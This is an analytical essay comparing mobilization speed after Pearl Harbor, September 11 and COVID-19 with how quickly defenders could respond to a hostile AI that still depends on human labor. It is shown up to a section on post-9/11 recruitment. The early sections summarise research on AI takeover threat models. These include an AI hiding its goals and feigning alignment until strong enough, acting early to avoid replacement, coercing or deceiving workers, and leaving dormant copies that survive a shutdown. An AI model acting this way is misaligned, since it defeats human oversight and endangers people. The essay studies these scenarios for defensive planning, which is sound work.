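# How fast societies mobilize after a surprise attack, and whether they could outpace a hostile AI

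## What would each side have to do once an AI was known to be hostile?

A society mobilizes when it rapidly redirects workers, factories and public authority to one urgent purpose, usually war. The United States mobilized after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Governments did something similar, for different ends, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 and when COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020. The speed of mobilization matters to people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence because an AI might turn against people while it still needs them.

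AI systems run on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips. People operate the power plants, fix the machines and run the chip factories. If an AI involved in much of this work turned out to be hostile, many of those people would stop working, and some would start working against it. The AI would then be short of labor just as its opponents were redirecting their own.

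A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would oppose. It need not be malicious. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect conflict to come from AI systems trying to achieve their goals, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal and people can switch a system off. Revealed hostility is the point at which governments and the public widely accept that an AI is acting against them, which may be months after it began doing harm. The defenders are the governments, firms and people trying to stop the AI.

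### Self-sufficient AI

How much the AI loses at that point depends on what it can do without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do, proposed a threshold in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She described a population of AI systems together with everything physical that keeps it going: the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

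To be self-sufficient, an AI would have to repair and eventually replace its own power supply and buildings. It would also have to expand by mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centers and power stations. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but it is not self-sufficient if those robots do not exist and people still do the work. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to reach this milestone within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put his median at 50 years.

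An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would stop running too, since nobody would be left to keep the power on. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, reached the same view after his team looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he listed four things it would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human support. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

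*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal version of the argument, modelling human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. If the AI systems cannot restore themselves after a failure, a shrinking human population leaves fewer people to repair the damage from each shock. The AI population then falls, and so does the harm it does. Under the model's assumptions, the AI therefore cannot drive humans to extinction. That protection disappears once AI can restore itself and grow without humans. The model concerns selection over many generations of AI systems, so it indicates the direction of change but not how quickly it would happen.

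A walkout removes the same labor as the workers' deaths would, but living workers can come back. The AI could pay, deceive or threaten them into returning. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and hold it while people still did key physical jobs, and that it could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people. So an AI needs self-sufficiency to survive without any human help, but it may need much less than that to win.

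A patient AI would presumably wait rather than reveal its hostility early. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI weaker than humans would have reason to hide its goals and pretend to be aligned until it could act on them. It might still be exposed early if somebody caught it. It might also act too soon. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that expects its developer to replace it with a newer version may act even with poor odds, because waiting means certain failure.

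### The defenders' five intervals

People have two kinds of leverage over an AI that still needs them. They can withhold what they supply to it, for example through a walkout, or they can harm it, for example by cutting the power to a data center. Mohseni (2026) draws this distinction in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* and assumes that both kinds of leverage weaken as AI becomes more capable. When the AI's hostility is revealed therefore matters as well as how fast people respond.

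That speed is easier to compare across history if one cuts it into pieces. Economists already do this. In 1948 Milton Friedman, writing about how governments might steady an economy, split the delay in any policy into three lags: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Mobilization calls for a finer division of the last part, because closing something, moving people and producing something new can take very different amounts of time. That gives five intervals:

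1. From the event to recognition. The clock starts with the attack or outbreak and stops when governments and the public broadly accept what has happened.
2. From recognition to decision, when somebody with the authority to act gives the order.
3. From decision to stopping, when the old activity has largely ceased.
4. From stopping to the movement of workers, when large numbers of people have taken up the new task.
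5. From the movement of workers to large new output.

Real events don't always follow these steps. Workers may move before the old work has stopped, and some emergencies need little new production. The first interval can even be negative, as Friedman noted of his own first lag, if people forecast the need well enough to act before it arises.

Friedman also gives a reason to measure the pieces separately. He suspected, on admittedly thin evidence, that the policies a government can adopt fastest take the longest to work. A central bank can buy bonds at once, but the purchases affect spending only later. Public spending takes a long time to arrange but then employs people almost immediately.

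For a hostile AI, the first two intervals are the least clear, because its actions would be harder to interpret than the bombing of a harbor. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs that an AI is escaping human control, and no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It adds that containment may not work if the AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

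The defenders would try to shut down the infrastructure the AI depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds that an advanced AI needs to operate at global scale: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Gruetzemacher proposes escalating from isolating a single facility, to shutting down groups of data centers and parts of the network, to cutting power and production widely. People depend on the same grids and factories. He expects the last step to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for the point at which humanity was about to lose control altogether.

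Even a successful shutdown may leave copies of the AI dormant on ordinary devices. If they survive, Gruetzemacher argues, switching everything back on returns the defenders to where they started. He thinks replacing the networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but doubts anyone would do this short of a near-existential disaster. So the defenders may also have a lot to produce: supplies to carry people through a shutdown, and perhaps new equipment to replace what they no longer trust.

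### The AI's two tasks

The AI has to keep running with fewer workers, and it has to replace them.

For the first task, Mohseni's model measures the AI's independence from humans on a scale from 0 to 1, as the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if human labor and institutions were no longer sustained. At 0.3, the AI would get 30 percent of its former output from the same resources. A single fraction simplifies a real walkout, in which some losses would take effect the same day and others only when a part wore out. The number of people involved is also uncertain, though Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions.

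The replacements could be robots or other people. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

The second task depends on the first, because an AI without working computers cannot direct any construction. *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?* (Korhonen, 2026) shows how that can go wrong, using a small interactive model that tracks three quantities: human industry, machine industry that runs without people, and the computing power available to the AI. The AI's attacks reduce human industry, which regrows after damage. Machine industry wears out, but it grows faster when the AI has more computing power and more support from either kind of industry. Computing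 power gradually moves toward the level this industrial support can sustain.

If the AI attacks early, it damages the human industry that keeps its computers running. Computing power then falls, machine industry grows more slowly, and both sides can collapse. If the AI waits until machine industry passes the threshold where it can replace human industry, the AI can survive losing it. The outcome depends on how hard the AI attacks, how long it waits, how fast it builds, where the threshold is, and how quickly human industry recovers.

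Korhonen chose the values for illustration, so the model cannot show which outcome is likely. The model also has any surviving human industry keep supporting the AI's computers, but once the AI was known to be hostile, the people in that industry could refuse to do that work. If they did, turning openly hostile early would be more dangerous for the AI than it is in the model, at least while they kept refusing.

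### Stopping, building and how to measure growth

Stopping means halting an activity, such as flights, car production or the power supply to a site. The operator of a data center that draws 100 megawatts can cut the draw to zero within minutes by opening the breakers. This takes a few people, an order and access to the breakers. Keeping the power off is a separate job, particularly if somebody wants to restore it.

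Building means creating new output or capacity, such as aircraft, vaccines or robots. Suppose a robot factory takes eight months to build and then makes 1,000 robots a month. It makes none in the first eight months, regardless of what anyone has decided or spent, and 4,000 by the end of the first year. Building also needs every input at once, so one missing component can hold up a production line that has everything else.

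Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is one measure of how fast output grows. In her debate with Lee, Cotra gave the example of 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after, a doubling time of one year. Going from 1,000 a year to about a million takes ten doublings, which is ten years at that pace. If the doubling time were six months, it would take five years.

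The annual production multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses it to compare industries before and after a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in how much of a product buyers want. In the factory example, 4,000 robots in the first year and 12,000 in the second give a multiplier of 3. When growth is steady, a doubling time of T months gives a multiplier of 2 to the power 12/T, so a six-month doubling time gives a multiplier of 4 and a twelve-month one gives 2.

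Both measures can mislead. The factory's multiplier was 3 although it never made more than 1,000 robots a month, and in its third year the multiplier would drop to 1. A large multiplier on a tiny base may also leave very little. An industry that quadruples from 10 machines has only 40, and whether that is enough depends on how many workers the machines have to replace.

### Why these three shocks

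Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19 have some practical advantages as evidence. Each began suddenly enough to measure how long the response took, though the starting point is less clear for the virus. Each also left extensive records, including orders, production figures and surveys. Public action came fast in all three cases, so they show how quickly societies can mobilize, but they are not typical, because many serious threats have prompted no comparable response.

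Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19 also required different responses. After Pearl Harbor, the United States mostly had to build ships, aircraft and tanks in enormous numbers. The first response to September 11 was mostly to halt activity, above all flights, and later work involved more guarding, searching and reorganising than mass production. During COVID-19, people had to stop much of their ordinary contact while manufacturers made masks, tests and eventually vaccines. A hostile AI could require some mixture of these responses, and relying on a single case would give a misleading estimate of how long that mixture takes.

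The wartime production record is also relevant to the AI's side, because Denain and Rivière use it to estimate how fast robot output might grow. They are unsure whether it overstates or understates that growth. Demand for a robot that could do most manual work might be far larger than any wartime order, but wartime governments could make whole industries switch production.

The opponents also differed. Japan had an industrial economy and fought for years, the September 11 attackers belonged to a small organisation with no industry, and a virus cannot plan. None of them was inside the defenders' own power grids, factories and communications, as a hostile AI might be.

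## How quickly did the United States turn to war production after Pearl Harbor?

Recognition, the first of the five intervals, was largely over in a day. Congress declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941, the day after the attack, with one dissenting vote, in the House. Germany and Italy declared war on the United States three days later, and Congress declared war on them the same day. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war administration, describes former opponents of intervention as the first to admit their error. Surveys in the spring of 1942 still found some 17 million Americans who opposed the war effort in some way, as Gropman notes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996).

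The decisions took longer and came in pieces:

- December 18, 1941: Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let the president move functions from one government agency to another.
- January 1, 1942: The government froze the sale of new cars.
- January 6: President Roosevelt announced targets for the year of 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks, 20,000 antiaircraft guns and 8 million tons of shipping.
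- January 16: Roosevelt created the War Production Board and gave its chairman, the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, broad power over factories and raw materials.
- January 24: Nelson handed rationing to the Office of Price Administration.
- February 10: The last civilian car left the line, by Gropman's account. *Rationing on the Homefront* gives this as the date of the last Ford and February 22 as the official end for the whole industry.
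- March 27: A Second War Powers Act strengthened the government's hand in requisitioning property and allocating materials.
- April 18: Roosevelt set up the War Manpower Commission to coordinate the supply of labor. It could not draft, assign or punish civilian workers.
- September: The government decided to ration gasoline nationwide. Shoes, meat and processed foods followed in the spring of 1943.

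On the day of the attack, Nelson and his colleagues agreed that converting the car industry was the first and biggest job. But the companies didn't build their last car until 65 days later, or 77 by the official date, and the government allowed them to build a little over 100,000 cars and light trucks in January.

The government took far longer to settle who was in charge. Nelson left military purchasing to the Army and Navy, and Roosevelt seldom backed him in disputes with them. Quarrels between agencies went up to the president until May 27, 1943, when Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization to settle them. This was nearly 18 months after Pearl Harbor and only about half a year before arms production peaked. Gropman thinks the confusion reduced output, though he admits it is hard to say how much difference a better system would have made.

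### What the factories produced

The War Production Board's tally, which Gropman reprints, combines the second half of 1940 with 1941.

| | July 1940 to Dec. 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 23,240 | 47,836 | 85,898 | 96,318 |
| Tanks | 4,203 | 23,884 | 29,497 | 17,565 |
| Merchant and other Maritime Commission ships | 136 | 760 | 1,949 | 1,786 |

The first column covers 18 months, so it makes the early period look more productive than it was. The country made 309 tanks in all of 1940. According to the historian Christopher Tassava, the Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered merchant ships, got 106 ships from its yards from 1938 to 1940 and almost as many in 1941 alone.

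In 1942, American shipyards met Roosevelt's target by building about 8.1 million tons of ships, while aircraft plants reached 80 percent of their target and tank plants 53 percent. Hanson Baldwin, the military expert of the New York Times, had guessed that aircraft production might double in a year but would probably not triple, and he was about right.

The military's share of the economy rose more slowly than the speeches suggested. Tassava puts defense spending at 1.6 percent of gross domestic product in 1940, 5.1 percent in 1941, 15.9 percent in 1942, 32.2 percent in 1943 and 36 percent in 1944. His spending figures are for federal budget years, which then ended in June, so they lag calendar-year figures. Estimates by the economic historian Mark Harrison, reprinted by Gropman, are 1, 13, 36, 47 and 47 percent for the same years, based on a narrower measure of national output. The St. Louis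 Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* (2020) puts defense spending above 40 percent of GDP in both 1943 and 1944. By any of these measures, the country needed at least a full year of war to come close to its eventual level of spending.

### How a car maker converted

Ford is a useful example because it both converted old plants and built a new one. Stopping the car line was the easy part, since that took an order and an end to the supply of parts. Ford then had to clear the floor of equipment that was useless for making aircraft engines. Each die, a shaped metal block for pressing sheet steel, made one particular door or fender, and the jigs and conveyors were set to the dimensions of one model.

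Retooling took the most time. Engineers had to obtain drawings of the new product, break it down into parts, work out the order of assembly, and then find or build a tool for each operation. Many of these were machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal to shape, and a 1941 survey of the aircraft industry had found that these were the worst shortage in defense production. Retooling a car plant for military vehicles meant months without any output, according to EBSCO's account of the industry. Workers could learn some of the new job in the meantime, but they could not practise on the new machines until they arrived.

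Some firms did not know what they would be making. About a month after Pearl Harbor, William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who ran the main production agency, met the car makers and asked which of them could make machine guns or knew somebody who could. The story comes from Bruce Catton, a wartime official who disliked Knudsen's agency, so his account may be a little unfair to Knudsen.

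War production at the car companies lagged well behind the end of civilian car production. Tassava notes that the companies converted fully only in 1942 and began to contribute substantially to aircraft production only in 1943. But by the end of the war they had made more than half of the country's aircraft engines, four-fifths of its tanks and tank parts, and 27,000 complete aircraft.

### Willow Run

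Most of Ford's bombers came from a new factory at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. In January 1941 Ford's manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in California, which had designed the B-24, a four-engine bomber. Consolidated was aiming to build one aircraft a day. Sorensen drew up a plan overnight in his hotel room to build one an hour, in a factory that would cost $200 million and employ 100,000 people, according to Don Sherman in the Belleville Area Independent.

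Men began clearing the woods for Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in March 1941. Ford broke ground in April, and the first bomber flew in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* reports that the first aircraft left the line within 14 months, a few months earlier. Either way, that was quick for a 3.5-million-square-foot factory built on farmland, though the Detroit papers were unimpressed and called it "Willit Run?"

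A factory that has built its first aircraft is still a long way from volume production. Ford's team had divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, each with its own place in the build sequence. This method works very well if the design stays the same, but the Army kept changing it. It made eight rounds of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and more after the plant opened. Each change meant altering expensive tools, and some stopped production altogether.

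Willow Run reached its promised rate in the spring of 1944, three years after breaking ground. That April its workers finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a collection of photographs and notes from The Henry Ford museum. The war in Europe ended 13 months later.

Ford broke ground eight months before Pearl Harbor. If it had started in December 1941 and moved at the same pace, the first bomber would have flown in about May 1943, and production would have reached one bomber an hour around the end of 1944. Wartime urgency might have shortened that schedule a little, but it could equally have made tools and builders harder to get.

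### Synthetic rubber

The rubber program had less of a head start. The United States grew almost no natural rubber and bought most of it from Southeast Asia. Japan's conquests cut off nearly all of this supply by April 1942, as Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, recounts in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Many people had foreseen this danger.

According to the official figures in Gropman, rubber imports fell from about 208,000 tons in the first quarter of 1942 to 46,000 in the second and 11,000 in the third. Synthetic plants could not fill the gap, as they made about 8,400 tons in 1941 and 22,500 in 1942. From April to December 1942, imports and synthetic output together totaled about 94,000 tons, roughly a quarter of what civilians alone had used over nine months before the war.

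The country relied on its rubber stockpile, which held 540,000 tons when it entered the war, a little over a year of normal civilian use. The government rationed tires, rationed gasoline mainly to reduce tire wear, and expanded the recovery of old rubber. Meanwhile, it paid 97 percent of the cost of building the new synthetic rubber industry.

Quarterly production of synthetic rubber rose from 10,500 tons at the start of 1943 to 121,500 at the end, close to the prewar rate of civilian consumption, and totaled about 763,000 tons in 1944. It therefore took about two years from Pearl Harbor to replace the lost natural rubber on a large scale, even with government money, top priority and a chemistry that already worked. A smaller stockpile would have run out before the plants were ready.

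### Where the workers came from

At first, labor was easier to find than machinery because the Depression had left so many people without jobs. Tassava puts unemployment at 8.1 million in 1940, 5.6 million in 1941, 2.7 million in 1942, 1.1 million in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. *Victory* (1942), the Office for Emergency Management's weekly bulletin, reported 4.2 million unemployed in January 1942. A country near full employment would have had to take most of its new workers from other jobs.

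Women were the other large source of workers. Their number in the labor force rose from about 14.2 million in 1940 to 19.2 million in 1944. They made up a third of aircraft workers by 1943 and 38 percent of the workforce at Willow Run. In Britain and the Soviet Union, only about 30 percent of women over 14 were at home, half the American share. The average work week in industry also rose, from 37.7 hours in 1939 to 45.2 in 1944.

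The armed forces and war industry drew on the same population. More than 16 million people served, including about 10 million men who were drafted. Some 6,500 local draft boards decided who could stay at work, and officials in charge of production had no authority over them. In February 1943 the War Manpower Commission listed jobs that should no longer protect a man from the draft, but the boards ignored the list, and the commission withdrew it that December. The Army also had to correct mistakes, releasing 2,800 copper miners in 1942 because the country needed copper more than soldiers.

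Congress never passed a law assigning civilians to jobs, though Roosevelt asked for one in 1944 and again in 1945. The government mostly relied on wages, patriotism and the threat of the draft to fill the jobs it wanted filled. That worked less well as labor ran short. By June 1943 a third of the West Coast shipyards were behind schedule, and the government took about another year to introduce limits on changing jobs and on hiring.

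Workers who moved also needed housing. Planners at Willow Run assumed that workers would commute, and then needed a new settlement to help house about 40,000 of them. Before Pearl Harbor, Knudsen's agency, the Office of Production Management, had started large retraining programs and urged manufacturers to hire women in August 1941.

Strikes continued throughout the mobilization, with about 3,000 in 1942. The country lost 13.5 million working days to them in 1943, three times as many as the year before. That comes to about a quarter of a day for each employed civilian, so strikes can explain delays at particular plants but not much more.

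### How much was ready before the attack?

The United States had begun turning to war production before Pearl Harbor, contrary to the popular story that a peaceful country mobilized only after the attack. *Defensive War* estimates that about 15 percent of American industrial output was already devoted to war production when Congress declared war. American factories had built nearly 29,000 aircraft between January 1940 and the attack.

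The buildup began before Pearl Harbor, with funding. In the second half of 1940 Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, about nine times what the Army and Navy together had spent in the 1937 budget year. A Senate committee voted 11 to 10 for a tax break that let companies write off new arms plants over five years. Congress authorized a huge naval expansion in July 1940 and a peacetime draft that September. British and French orders had already helped American aircraft makers expand, and the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the government supply allies that could no longer pay.

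These orders and plants had the time they needed to take effect. By the end of 1941 the government had committed $5.9 billion to 738 plant projects, according to the Office for Emergency Management. Total spending on factory construction was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, after which it fell. A good part of factory output in 1942 and 1943 came from decisions made before Pearl Harbor. This is an example of Friedman's negative lag, in which action begins before the event.

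Growth rates show much the same pattern, except in munitions. In the historian Alan Milward's indices of manufacturing output, which Tassava reprints, aircraft output grew 2.6-fold in 1941 and 2.7-fold in 1942, so the annual multiplier hardly changed after the attack. The multiplier rose from 2.4 to 2.9 for shipbuilding and from 3 to 5.1 for munitions. But the same multiplier is hard to keep up on a much larger base, and growth might well have slowed without the attack.

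Pearl Harbor seems to have mattered most where preparation had met resistance. Car makers did not want to give up a booming market to rivals who kept selling. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, the official in charge of prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in future car production. The Office of Production Management, which was full of industrialists, objected, and Roosevelt moved responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson to that office. Cuts began later that year, but car production did not stop until the country was at war.

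Between the wars, the Army's planners assumed that mobilization would begin on a single "M-Day", along with the declaration of war, because they could not believe that Americans would start sooner. If they had been right, the output of 1942 would have been far smaller.

Gropman argues that there was no production miracle. Total industrial production grew 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38 percent in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. The arms came mainly from switching existing industry to new products and from government money for plants. The United States also had plentiful raw materials and two oceans to keep bombers away, while the Soviet Union had to move factories out of the path of an invasion. Gropman is persuasive about total output, but the question here is speed, and he concedes that the country reached its maximum output impressively fast.

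### More orders than the economy could fill

*Regulating the Flow of Materials*, a later chapter of the official history, describes how the economy gradually used up its spare capacity between the spring and autumn of 1942, until war orders apparently exceeded what the nation could make.

Money no longer limited production, but each agency still behaved as if it did. According to HistoryNet, the Army and Navy signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could produce with the materials available, and manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share. The priority system broke down because everything was urgent. When too many orders had the top rating, A-1, officials added A-1-A. When too many orders got that rating too, they extended the scale down to A-1-J, and then added an AA band on top. Military estimates of raw material needs could be very wrong. One put the copper needed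 for two years of war at 25,000 tons, when the real figure was nearly a million.

Robert Nathan, Simon Kuznets and Stacy May, three economists at the War Production Board, compared the military's demands with estimates of national output and the labor force. They concluded that the economy could not meet those demands on the proposed schedule. Their opponents were General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply; Admiral Samuel Robinson of Navy procurement; and Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Lacey's history of the dispute, says the two sides were arguing over whether production could support a successful invasion in 1943.

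The military had a reasonable case for asking too much. Roosevelt had deliberately set high targets, and in 1942 industry did beat some cautious forecasts. Nelson once doubted that the country could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, but it eventually supplied more. Still, an impossible program does harm even if it encourages people. Under such a program, a country starts factories that will never get materials and produces engines for which there are no airframes. The government converted locomotive works to make tanks and then ran short of locomotives.

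The economists won the main point. In late 1942 Nelson persuaded the military to scale back its demands for 1943, and the War Production Board announced a plan to allocate steel, copper and aluminum directly. That plan took full effect only in the third quarter of 1943. By then Nathan's planning committee had already held its final meeting, on April 1, according to the board's published minutes.

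### Did mobilization make factories less productive?

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient during the war. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or roughly a tenth in total, and by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. Most accounts of the war assume that factories became more efficient as they gained experience, and many examples fit that pattern. A Liberty ship, the standard cargo vessel, took 105 days to build in July 1942 and, less than a year later, about 50 days.

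Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that the main reason was the sudden change in what factories made. In his account, workers and managers had to start again with unfamiliar products, and most of what they learned applied only to those products. Shortages and hoarding left some plants idle, and the loss of natural rubber made things worse.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, takes nearly the opposite view of the war's legacy. Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth* quotes a passage in which he argues that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the great rise in American productivity in the middle of the century. This dispute concerns the following decades and has little bearing on how fast a country can mobilize.

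*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses archival records of individual aircraft production lines to test whether surges in orders made plants more productive. Earlier studies had mostly shown that plants that had already produced more were more productive, which does not prove that the orders caused the improvement. Ilzetzki compared plants as the military's needs shifted between types of aircraft during the war, for reasons unrelated to how well a given plant was run. Plants that received a surge of orders did become more productive, mainly those already short of capacity. They improved their methods, sent work out to other firms and reduced absenteeism.

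The two findings can both be right. Ilzetzki studies how aircraft production lines responded to rising demand. Field measures all of manufacturing, including plants that had switched products and were still learning to make the new one. His wartime figures are the weakest part of his case, because it is hard to value a bomber against the cars the same workers would otherwise have built. The comparison with 1948 avoids much of that problem, since both end years were in peacetime, but it is less informative about the months of conversion.

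If Field is even roughly right, a hurried conversion uses more labor and equipment per unit of output than the old work did, possibly for several years. The United States could meet this extra demand in 1941 partly because more than five million Americans were still looking for work.

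## What changed in the hours, months and years after September 11?

On the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist militant group then based in Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners over the eastern United States. They flew two into the towers of the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the military's headquarters near Washington. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

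The fastest responses took minutes, and the slowest took years.

### Flight 93

The passengers of United Airlines Flight 93 learned what was happening and fought back within half an hour of the hijacking. According to *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the plane left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late because of airport traffic. When the hijackers seized the cockpit at 9:28, the second tower had been burning for 25 minutes and the attacks were all over the news.

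The hijackers of United 93 announced that they had a bomb and told everyone to stay seated. The passengers might have obeyed in an ordinary hijacking, in which the hijackers land and make demands. But at least ten passengers and two crew members phoned people on the ground, and the attacks in New York came up in at least five of the calls. One caller said the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers attacked at 9:57. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the plane to throw them off their feet, and at 10:03 he crashed it, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

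People on the earlier flights had less information. Many passengers on American Airlines Flight 11, the first plane to hit, thought there was a medical emergency in first class. On United 175, one man told his mother that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit, but he called only about four minutes before the plane struck the South Tower. The 33 passengers on Flight 93 had time, accurate news and no reason to wait for permission. They were also a small group in one place, facing the same danger.

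Officials had some of this information earlier and failed to pass it on. At 9:07, air traffic controllers in Boston asked the national command center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to warn airborne pilots to secure their cockpits. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the command center did so. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began warning his flights at 9:19 on his own initiative. His message reached Flight 93 at 9:24. The captain asked him to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked two minutes after that reply.

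### Emptying the sky

The airlines and regional controllers stopped flights before the national authorities did. At about 9:00 an American Airlines executive held the airline's departures in the Northeast. Within ten minutes American had grounded its waiting flights nationwide, and United followed. After the second plane crashed at 9:03, controllers in Boston and New York halted traffic in their regions. At 9:25 the FAA's command center stopped all takeoffs in the country while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do it.

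At 9:42 the command center learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, its national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in US airspace to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given that order before. About 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident, and the government let commercial flights resume two days later.

Sliney gave his order 56 minutes after the first crash. He could do so partly because everything he needed was already in place. Controllers had radio contact with pilots, airports were within reach, and landing aircraft was routine work.

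The military response needed approval from more people and went badly. Under FAA procedures, a request for fighter jets had to pass through several levels of the agency and then through the Pentagon. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept Flight 93. Thirteen minutes later the command center raised the question with headquarters, where an official replied that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters made the request. The military first heard about the flight at 10:07, four minutes after it had crashed.

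### Laws and a war within weeks

On September 14, Congress authorized the president to use force against those responsible for the attacks. As in 1941, only one member of Congress voted no, in the House. President Bush signed the measure on September 18. On October 26, three days after sponsors introduced the final bill, he signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance and search.

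The first CIA team entered Afghanistan on September 26, American and British forces began bombing on October 7, and the Taliban government lost Kabul on November 13, nine weeks after the attacks. The United States had to move forces a long way, but it fought this campaign with ships, aircraft and missiles it already owned, so it did not have to wait for new ones to be built. Afghan opponents of the Taliban did most of the fighting on the ground.

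### Hiring a new airport workforce

In 2001, private companies employed the people who screened passengers. On November 19, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and told it to replace them with federal employees. The TSA had a year to replace the passenger screeners and until December 31, 2002, to replace the baggage screeners.

The Transportation Security Administration started with 12 employees. By July 13, 2002, it had hired 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it thought it needed, according to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. That was 7.5 percent after almost eight months, with four months left before its deadline. Government testers were still getting fake weapons and explosives past screeners in almost a quarter of attempts at 32 of the largest airports, GAO told Congress.

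The TSA then met both deadlines. At the peak that autumn, the agency and its contractors were hiring about 5,000 screeners a week. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) reports 1.7 million applications and 55,600 hires.

But the background checks could not keep up with the hiring. Some screeners started work before anyone had checked their criminal records, and others kept their jobs for weeks or months after failing a check. More than 500 boxes of paperwork sat unprocessed for months. At the end of May 2003, over half of the screeners still had at least one check outstanding, and the agency did not clear most of the backlog until October.

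The hiring also cost far more than planned. The main recruitment contract had an original ceiling of $104 million and was settled for $741 million, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005). The contractor, NCS Pearson, had expected to assess 35,000 people at its existing offices to find 30,000 screeners. The TSA then decided that candidates should drive no more than two hours, and had the company open about 150 temporary centers, including one at a resort in Telluride, Colorado. NCS Pearson assessed more than nine times as many people as planned in less than half the time. Auditors found that $298 million of its charges lacked proper documentation.

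The deadline probably caused some of that waste. The TSA signed the contract before it knew how many screeners it wanted, and it did not give NCS Pearson a schedule of airports until June 2002. If it had settled those questions first, it would have spent less but very likely finished late. CBS News quoted a passengers' advocate who called the effort almost a Herculean task and a critic who complained that it had cost much more than it should have.

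The Department of Homeland Security took longer still. Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, and most of its 22 agencies, including the TSA, moved into it on March 1, 2003, almost 18 months after the attacks. Most of its more than 170,000 employees had already worked for the government and kept doing much the same job.

### Recruits, reservists and spending

Most Americans went on with their ordinary work. The 55,600 screeners were about one in every 2,600 American workers, and they mostly replaced existing screeners. The government did not ration anything or convert any major industry. Bush encouraged Americans to keep flying and taking vacations.

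The armed forces did not grow much either. Official totals do not show the lift in recruitment that Fox News has described as the biggest since World War II. The Department of Defense's *Population Representation in the Military Services* (2003) gives about 183,000 new recruits to the active forces in the budget year that ended on September 30, 2001. The department counted nearly 182,000 in the following year, the first full one after the attacks. Applications rose 3 percent, from about 370,000 to nearly 381,000, according to CNA's *Characteristics of Active Component Non-Prior Service Applicants*.

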